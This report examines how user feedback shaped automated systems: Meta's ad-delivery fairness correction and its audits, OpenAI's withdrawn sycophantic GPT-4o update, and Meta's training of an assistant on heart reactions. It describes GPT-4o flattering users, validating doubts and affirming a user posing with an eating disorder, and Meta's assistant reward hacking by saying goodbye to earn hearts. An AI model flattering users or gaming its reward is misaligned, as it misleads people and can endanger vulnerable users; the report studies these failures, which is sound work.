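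## Meta's correction of ad delivery and its outside evaluation

Several years before the Dutch and French decisions, Meta began changing how it handled housing, job and credit ads in the United States. It first hid users' sex and age from one of its tools, but this did little to reduce skew. Under a later settlement with the US government, it began measuring who had seen each housing ad and adjusting its bids in response.

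### Hiding sex and age from the software

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as its customers or staff, and finds other users who resemble them. An employer with a mostly male staff could end up targeting mostly men. In March 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed to give housing, job and credit advertisers a modified version called Special Ad Audiences. This version ignored profile fields including age, gender, relationship status, religious views and ZIP code, and looked for people with similar online behaviour.

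Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Lookalike Audiences with the modified version, Special Ad Audiences. They made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women, used each list to create one audience with each tool, and ran the same plain ad for Google Search to both audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% with Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% with Lookalike Audiences and over 95% with Special Ad Audiences.

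Hiding age worked no better. When the starting list was voters aged 18 to 24, ads targeted with either tool reached viewers with an average age of about 22. The researchers also simulated an employer looking for people like its current workforce, using a list of Facebook's own employees. Special Ad Audiences returned an audience heavily skewed towards men aged 25 to 34.

Software can infer someone's sex without being given it if enough of its other data correlates with sex. Sapiezynski and colleagues considered the result a natural consequence of how large systems with many inputs work, and did not accuse Facebook of building the tool badly or breaching the settlement.

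Meta has since withdrawn Special Ad Audiences. It says it also looks for inputs that describe protected characteristics and removes them from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the US and Canada. But skew can also come from people's behaviour, and correcting that requires checking who sees the ads.

### The 2022 settlement

The government's 2019 housing complaint ended in a settlement in June 2022. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system that would narrow the differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it.

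Meta and the Justice Department still had to agree on how far the gap should narrow, and the settlement would lapse if they failed. In January 2023 the department announced that the two sides had agreed on targets, which extended the court's oversight to four years. This was the first time a court had supervised Meta's ad targeting and delivery.

### Measuring the audience and adjusting the bids

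Meta calls its new system the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Its baseline is the *eligible audience*, everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system weights these people by the number of ads they saw, so a user who saw 300 ads counts three times as much as one who saw 100. Without the weighting, an ad could look skewed just because one group spends more time on Facebook.

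Once enough people have seen the ad, the system counts how many of its *impressions*, or appearances on a screen, went to each group. It takes users' sex from their profiles. Meta does not record race, so it estimates each user's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and ZIP code with census statistics to give a probability for each racial group. Meta assigns the user to the most likely group if that probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the group totals to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race.

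The system then compares the ad's impressions with the baseline. The settlement's measure of skew is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share of group − delivered share of group|,

where the sum runs over men and women, or over Black, Hispanic, white and other users. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.) Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but 70% of the impressions go to white users and only 5% to Black users. The variance is half of 10 plus 10, or 10%, because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from white to Black users to match the baseline.

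The system raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users to close the gap. Suppose too few women are seeing an ad, and in one woman's auction the ad is worth 2 cents while its best rival is worth 2.5 cents. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the ad is worth 2.6 cents and wins. The platform's estimate of how likely she is to click does not have to change. The system keeps measuring and adjusting while the ad runs.

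The software that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce variance. The correlations that undermined Special Ad Audiences presumably make this possible without data on sex or race.

Meta's engineers ran live A/B tests of the system. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a significant improvement in its fairness measure after Meta applied the system to all US housing ads.

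### The targets and the reviewer

The targets required a minimum share of housing ads to have a variance of 10% or less, and a smaller minimum share to have a variance of 5% or less. The table lists the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, alongside Meta's results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Target share of ads | Meta's result |
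|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer than that had no target.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the settlement's independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement barred both sides from proposing anyone they had already hired in the case and let the reviewer ask for any further information it needed to verify compliance.

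Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. The firm also ran artificial data through Meta's calculations. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for estimating race and that the privacy noise could affect them, but it judged both choices reasonable. It ran no test ads and received no information about what the correction cost advertisers.

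### The same ad with and without the correction

Imana, Heidemann and Korolova, who had audited job and college ads, worked with Zeyu Shen on *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the first independent test of the system using real ads. They ran each ad twice, with and without the housing label that switches the system on. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

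The two copies in each pair went to separate groups of North Carolina voters, and each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers tested all six ads for skew by sex and by race, using three sets of audiences, which made 36 pairs.

The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, and using it brought variance below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons.

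Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This is somewhat circular, since corrected ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was within about a percentage point of the racial mix of the accounts Meta had matched to the researchers' lists.

The corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The researchers concluded that Meta was passing the cost of the correction on to advertisers, and that fewer people saw the ads as a result. The two copies had separate audiences and so may have faced different competition, but repeating each test three times makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference.

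For the hair product ad, the researchers also looked at how many viewers each group gained or lost. They expected Facebook to show this ad mostly to Black women, and the correction did reduce the number of Black users and women who saw it. But in four of six comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. This is *levelling down*, which means making two groups more equal by reducing what the better-served group gets without giving the other group more.

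Variance can therefore improve while the people the correction should help gain little. A developer who trains an assistant to do better on one measure of sycophancy runs a similar risk. The hair product ad is an imperfect test of the harm, though, because the underserved groups were white users and men, who probably had little use for the product. Black users might still gain if Facebook corrected the delivery of a housing ad it had shown mainly to white people.

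The results for job and credit ads were worse. Meta had extended the system to these ads voluntarily, without binding targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when they gave it no label. Variance stayed above 10% under both the job and credit labels. This comparison used only one ad, but it suggests that Meta corrected job ads much less than housing ads, although earlier audits had found some of the clearest skew in job ads.

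A housing label may lead Meta to remove sensitive inputs as well as switch on the VRS, so either change could have reduced the skew in housing ads. But Meta says it removes the same inputs for job and credit ads, and those labels made little difference, so the removal of inputs is a less likely explanation.

### Meeting the targets without helping people

The evaluation identifies three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The most basic is that the targets count impressions instead of people. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women, and the platform shows the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The ad's variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen it. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) therefore argues that platforms should balance the number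 of people an ad reaches.

The terms also permit levelling down. Because they set no minimum for total impressions, a platform could meet every target by showing an ad to fewer people from the group that had been seeing more of it.

The third weakness is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally, so a platform could correct small advertisers' ads and leave the largest campaigns alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect from a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran in the US in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads miss the 10% threshold. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection.

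The researchers' estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. They did not find that Meta had singled out small advertisers in this way. But Guidehouse's published results can't rule the practice out, because they give only the share of ads that met each threshold. The researchers recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, and a check on the size of the ads that miss the thresholds.

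### Splitting the budget

The loss of reach might be acceptable if a more balanced audience required it. To find out, the researchers tried a simpler method. They split $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under Meta's system.

Across 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in each racial group and of each sex, at a lower cost per person. The researchers don't present splitting campaigns as a finished solution, and they warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions. Few landlords could split campaigns themselves, because they don't know the race of the people in their audience and Meta doesn't let them target housing ads by gender. Meta could do it for them using the race estimates it already makes. Advertisers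 could then see how much of their money went to each group, whereas Meta doesn't tell them how its current system changes their bids.

Meta presents the VRS as progress on a problem that has no agreed solution. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, said that approaches to fairness were still evolving but that Meta could not wait for consensus. He cited the reviewer's findings that Meta had met its targets, and noted that the company had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads. He wrote before the 2025 evaluation, so he could not respond to its findings on cost and reach.

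### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the government's *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl* (Williams, 2023). Meta's duty to run the system and the government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations were due to end the same day. It is unclear whether the parties extended the agreement or whether Meta still runs the system. Public reporting had declined well before then. The Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from October 2024.

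A new federal case looks less likely than it did in 2022. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026, 14 state attorneys general accuse the federal government of undermining protections against *disparate impact*, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. Skewed ad delivery can be a form of disparate impact. The attorneys general say that state laws against it remain enforceable.

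Meta may have chosen to keep the system running, as it did for job and credit ads. But the results for those ads suggest that a voluntary correction can be much weaker than one with binding targets.

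## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Meta changed its ad delivery over several years, under pressure from lawsuits and outside audits. OpenAI took four days to start withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained that it flattered them. The company later wrote that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse.

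### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

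In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a mild example of the behaviour. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a darker example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and the model responded with affirmations.

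OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could endanger users' mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't tie these cases to the April update, which was live for only a few days.

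### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin".

OpenAI said in its second account, on 2 May, that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the additions was the thumbs reward, which OpenAI thought had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

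Suppose the main reward lowers the score of an answer that praises a bad business plan, while the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raises it. The more weight developers give to those ratings, the less the main reward discourages the praise.

ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use what it has learned about a user in earlier chats, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

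OpenAI called all this an "early assessment", and it published no *ablation*, an experiment in which developers retrain a model without one ingredient to see what difference it makes. Even three changes can be combined in eight ways, counting the model with none of them. Testing each change separately covers only four of the eight, the model with no changes and the three models with one change each, and would miss any problem that arises only when changes interact. Without an ablation, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the thumbs reward caused.

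Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a more definite answer. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the view that user ratings mattered, but the report contains no measurements either.

The thumbs reward may not explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, which was released in late March and known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. At the time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". If OpenAI first added the thumbs reward in April, the reward can explain a further increase in flattery, but not why the March version was already too flattering.

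OpenAI's two accounts leave some doubt about when it began training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, it mentioned the ratings as a usual part of how it trains its models. In the second, it wrote that the April update had "introduced" them as an additional reward. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose training examples, but it didn't explain the difference.

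The incident is good evidence of drift, because OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy and the model became noticeably more sycophantic after an update. It is weaker evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause.

### Why the checks failed

None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared requests before release, covered areas including maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still encourage an honest user's bad idea.

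Some AI experts were surprised that OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, because its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's plain admission and hoped it would now test for every goal in its *Model Spec*, the published rules for how its models should behave.

The next check was an A/B test, in which the company gave different versions of the model to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

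But a member of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the journalists that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that before the launch, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" and were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and released the model anyway. In both accounts, managers chose favourable figures over the testers' judgement, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

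The A/B test results were not fully independent of the training. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just added thumbs ratings to the training. If users tend to like agreeable answers, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and a test based on their ratings will count that change as an improvement. Click rates are a poor check on Facebook's ad delivery for a similar reason, since only people the delivery system had selected to see an ad could click on it.

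An A/B test can still catch faults that users dislike, such as slow or confusing answers. To catch flattery, OpenAI needed to measure something other than approval, such as how often the model endorsed a bad plan.

People in the A/B test had liked HH, but its most vocal users hated it once OpenAI released it to everyone. The vocal users may have had different tastes. Compliments may also be pleasant at first but irritating after a weekend of them, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation about short-term feedback. The complaints were user feedback too, but they described exactly what was wrong, which a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not do.

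### Promises and objections

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and measure how well models followed the Model Spec. Volunteers would try some models before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

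In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, and would let users choose among several default personalities. It didn't promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, was glad that the company had published the second account, but he thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" and doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, wanted developers to stop basing rewards on user feedback altogether. He argued that a model that learns to game user ratings manipulates people, while gaming a maths test results in bad maths.

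OpenAI argues for using the ratings because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible when the assistant has misunderstood a request or written code that doesn't run. But users may also give a thumbs-down to an accurate answer that contradicts them, so negative ratings, like positive ones, can teach a model to agree with users. Developers could reduce this risk by using ratings to choose conversations for staff to review, instead of automatically rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

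### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published in August with the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, contains the first figures. OpenAI collected responses to conversations that resembled real use, scored them for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It then compared models on a fixed set of messages that might prompt a sycophantic answer. On this test, where lower is better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040.

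In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the assistant's responses to real users. The fast model's rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. This fixed the central weakness of the April test, because OpenAI now checked how the model behaved as well as whether people liked it.

It is hard to conclude more from these results because OpenAI doesn't explain in the card what its scores mean or exactly which responses count as sycophantic. Tests that define sycophancy differently can rank the same models in opposite orders. The comparison also uses the latest GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

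A model might learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer detects. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but worries that training against sycophancy will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't show whether this is happening, because the company doesn't say whether it used separate scoring methods for training and testing.

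OpenAI's later reports put more emphasis on *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5's fast model gave acceptable responses in 50.7% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A version released in October reached 97.6%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the August figure doesn't measure how often the model failed in ordinary conversations. It shows that a model with a much lower sycophancy score could still do badly on a related problem.

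The next model, GPT-5.1, did slightly worse than its predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum's discussion of the results includes no sycophancy score. Mowshowitz titled his review *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, where "glazes" is slang for "flatters excessively."

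OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) report no measure of sycophancy, although OpenAI tested both models for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy either. It gives emotional reliance scores of 0.987 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 would mean that every response was acceptable. None of the seven main safety points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, concerns sycophancy.

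Tests of emotional reliance can't fill this gap. An assistant could call a hopeless business plan brilliant and still score well on them, as long as it didn't encourage the user to depend on it. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests internally, but outsiders can't use these reports to track the August 2025 measure from one model to the next.

OpenAI published the broader test it had promised. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 requests covering 225 points in the Model Spec, with an AI model grading the answers. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant in 84%. Some of the rise may reflect changes to the rules after OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The overall percentages also combine sycophancy with many unrelated behaviours, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to reply only in haiku. The test averages fewer than three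 requests per point, which is too few to track one behaviour closely.

The company has also announced small changes in tone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies.

### User ratings after the rollback

User reactions still influence ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a *router*, software that chooses which model answers each request, and continuously trained the router on signals that included users' preferences and measured correctness. The router is closer to ad delivery than the thumbs reward was, because it chooses among finished models and doesn't change how any of them answers. In its release notes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but didn't specify whether staff had read users' comments or trained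 the model on their ratings.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep listening to users who enjoy a warmer assistant. It removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but OpenAI (2026) says it brought the model back after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes Altman as saying that some users "really love" GPT-4o and that it was also harming some users. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

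The same pressure affected its replacement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

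## Meta's training of an assistant on Love reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to users' heart emojis, then tested all three on people using the Meta AI chatbot. OpenAI never published a similar comparison of GPT-4o with and without its thumbs reward.

### Why Meta used hearts

Han and colleagues wanted an alternative to paid annotators, whose choices tend to reflect the researchers' idea of a good answer. They argue that this approach fails at the scale of a mass-market assistant, and that developers should aim for "utility, delight, and trust" among users. They present a Love reaction as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

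A user sends a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, by holding a finger on the assistant's message and picking the emoji. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts anyway because a product of Meta's size still collects plenty of them and their meaning is fairly clear.

New users who hearted a larger share of messages were also more likely to come back. The researchers checked whether users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much they had used the assistant on that day. When the share of messages a user had hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

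These differences are small. For someone with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%. They are also only correlations. People who already like the assistant may both send more hearts and come back more often, and if so, training it to attract hearts would not make anyone else stay. The live test could have shown whether the training makes more people stay, but Han and colleagues report only its effect on hearts.

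### Predicting a heart

The researchers called their heart-predicting reward model P[Love]. They started from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request and the assistant's reply. A random sample of a million messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts. They raised this to 100,000, or 10%, to give the model enough positive examples to learn from.

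Training minimised the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If s is 1 for a message with a heart and 0 for one without, and p is the model's estimate, then the loss is

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)].

The loss is largest when a prediction is confident and wrong. The weak point is the label s = 0, which covers replies that annoyed the user as well as good replies to people who never use emojis. The loss treats them all alike.

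On later conversations it had not seen, the model scored an AUROC of 0.85, which means it would rate a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time. But the two messages would usually come from different conversations. Hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, so part of the score may reflect the topic rather than the reply.

Reinforcement learning requires a harder task, ranking several replies to the same request. The researchers tested whether a model could learn this from single reactions, using a public Anthropic dataset of annotators' comparisons. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on the result. This model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs.

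That result is encouraging, but the test left out the main difficulty, which is that real Love reactions are spread less evenly across kinds of conversation. The researchers picked answers at random, so every kind of conversation had roughly equal numbers of good and bad labels.

P[Love] had two other faults. It sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. The researchers tried filtering such cases from the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias. The model also seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

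### Three weights

The assistant was a larger Llama 3 model. Han and colleagues trained it with three rewards: P[Love], a helpfulness score based on annotators' comparisons, and a safety score. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0 for the baseline model, 0.1 for the "moderate" one and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. At each step the assistant wrote four answers to a request, a reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely.

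The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the three models, and each model answered at least a million requests. The table combines the live results for hearts with the researchers' other measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
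| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts as the weight on the heart reward increased, a pattern known as *dose-response*. Since the models were otherwise trained identically and users were randomly assigned to them, this is strong evidence that the heart reward caused the increase.

The gain is less certain for the moderate model than for the aggressive one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the aggressive model. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because one enthusiastic user can send many hearts.

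The 28% rise in Love reactions was tiny in absolute terms, from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. To get it, Meta changed how the assistant spoke to everyone, including the great majority who never react.

The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model. The aggressive model's average score was 0.25 points lower than the baseline's. When two answers differ by that much, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time, so the loss is noticeable but moderate.

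Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both models trained on hearts, with no sign that the larger weight increased them further. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the assistant gained up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their figures don't support this for the aggressive model. They prefer the moderate one, which lost little helpfulness.

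The replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, although their length hardly changed. Among the most common uses of the assistant, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The models trained on Love reactions also started ending conversations. When one user said hello, the assistant replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, the aggressive model said goodbye, and repeated it after each further message.

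The cause was in the training data. People often send a heart when they have what they came for and are about to leave, which is also when the assistant tends to say goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, and P[Love] learned to score farewells highly. The prediction was sound for the conversations it came from. But the heart was probably for the help that came before the farewell, and an assistant can add a farewell without giving any help.

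This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward through features that correlate with it instead of through better answers. It is also a clear case of drift, since nobody at Meta wanted an assistant that said goodbye to users who had just started a conversation.

The training set-up made the hack easier because each reward applied to a separate set of requests. A reply could score well on predicted hearts without also having to score well for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn that reward only when the user really was leaving.

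They report visible reward hacking in the aggressive model but not in the moderate one, where they saw no repeated farewells. But the moderate model's weight of 0.1 still nearly tripled the share of messages containing "bye", and tripling the weight added less than another percentage point. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The drop in questions could matter more than the farewells, because a user who is never asked a question may not realise that the assistant has misunderstood them.

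Most of the 28% increase in hearts probably came from the warmer tone rather than from farewells. If every message containing "bye" attracted twice the usual number of hearts, the increase in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the total by only about 2%. The effect of farewells may be larger, since some don't contain the word. The researchers noticed "bye" because it was a single odd word that they could count, whereas a gradual increase in agreement would have been much harder to spot.

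Nie and colleagues, another team at Meta, later found the same cause in the company's chat characters. They noticed that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and linked this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy. They had also tried predicting heart reactions. They judged models that predict user signals "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning, and used two of them only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

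### A good prediction and a poor target

P[Love] predicted very well which assistants would get more Love reactions. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 requests, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions in live tests. They suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block any release that would please users less.

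The correlation shows that Meta could predict hearts, but not that hearts were worth pursuing. If people send hearts to cheerful goodbyes, an accurate predictor will favour cheerful goodbyes, and making it more accurate won't help. The researchers partly accept this, and warn that the score would over-weight positive tone if used alone.

The result is also limited because none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. Once an assistant is trained to raise a score, it can start giving answers for which the score is no longer reliable. P[Love] still ranked Meta's three models correctly, but a different reward model did worse for Nie and colleagues. On requests from real users, it scored their twelfth version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet in the live test active users engaged with the characters 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65%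 as a warning sign.

A developer could instead reward a mixture of behaviours, as the company Slingshot AI did with its mental health chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* reports that, in simulations, choosing the replies most likely to make users voice agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a mixture of 26 signals did. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and revealed less distress. The researchers call this sycophancy, although they inferred it from the users' behaviour and didn't check whether the chatbot had endorsed anything false. In a live test, a model trained on the mixture raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points.

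### What Meta did not measure

Han and colleagues did not test any of their models for sycophancy. Neither the change in tone nor the helpfulness and safety scores show whether the models became more sycophantic. A cheerful assistant may still correct its users, and the scores could stay steady while the assistant became more willing to agree.

Even a standard sycophancy test might have missed the problem. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted validation. With more of these users, the model more often told people who were at fault that they had done nothing wrong, but its results on common tests of sycophancy and empathy barely changed.

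Han and colleagues broke down the live results by what people used the assistant for, but not by sex, age or any other personal characteristic. They also don't report who sends Love reactions, so the study provides no evidence for or against stereotyping.

### Warmth and accuracy

A warmer tone may make an assistant less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

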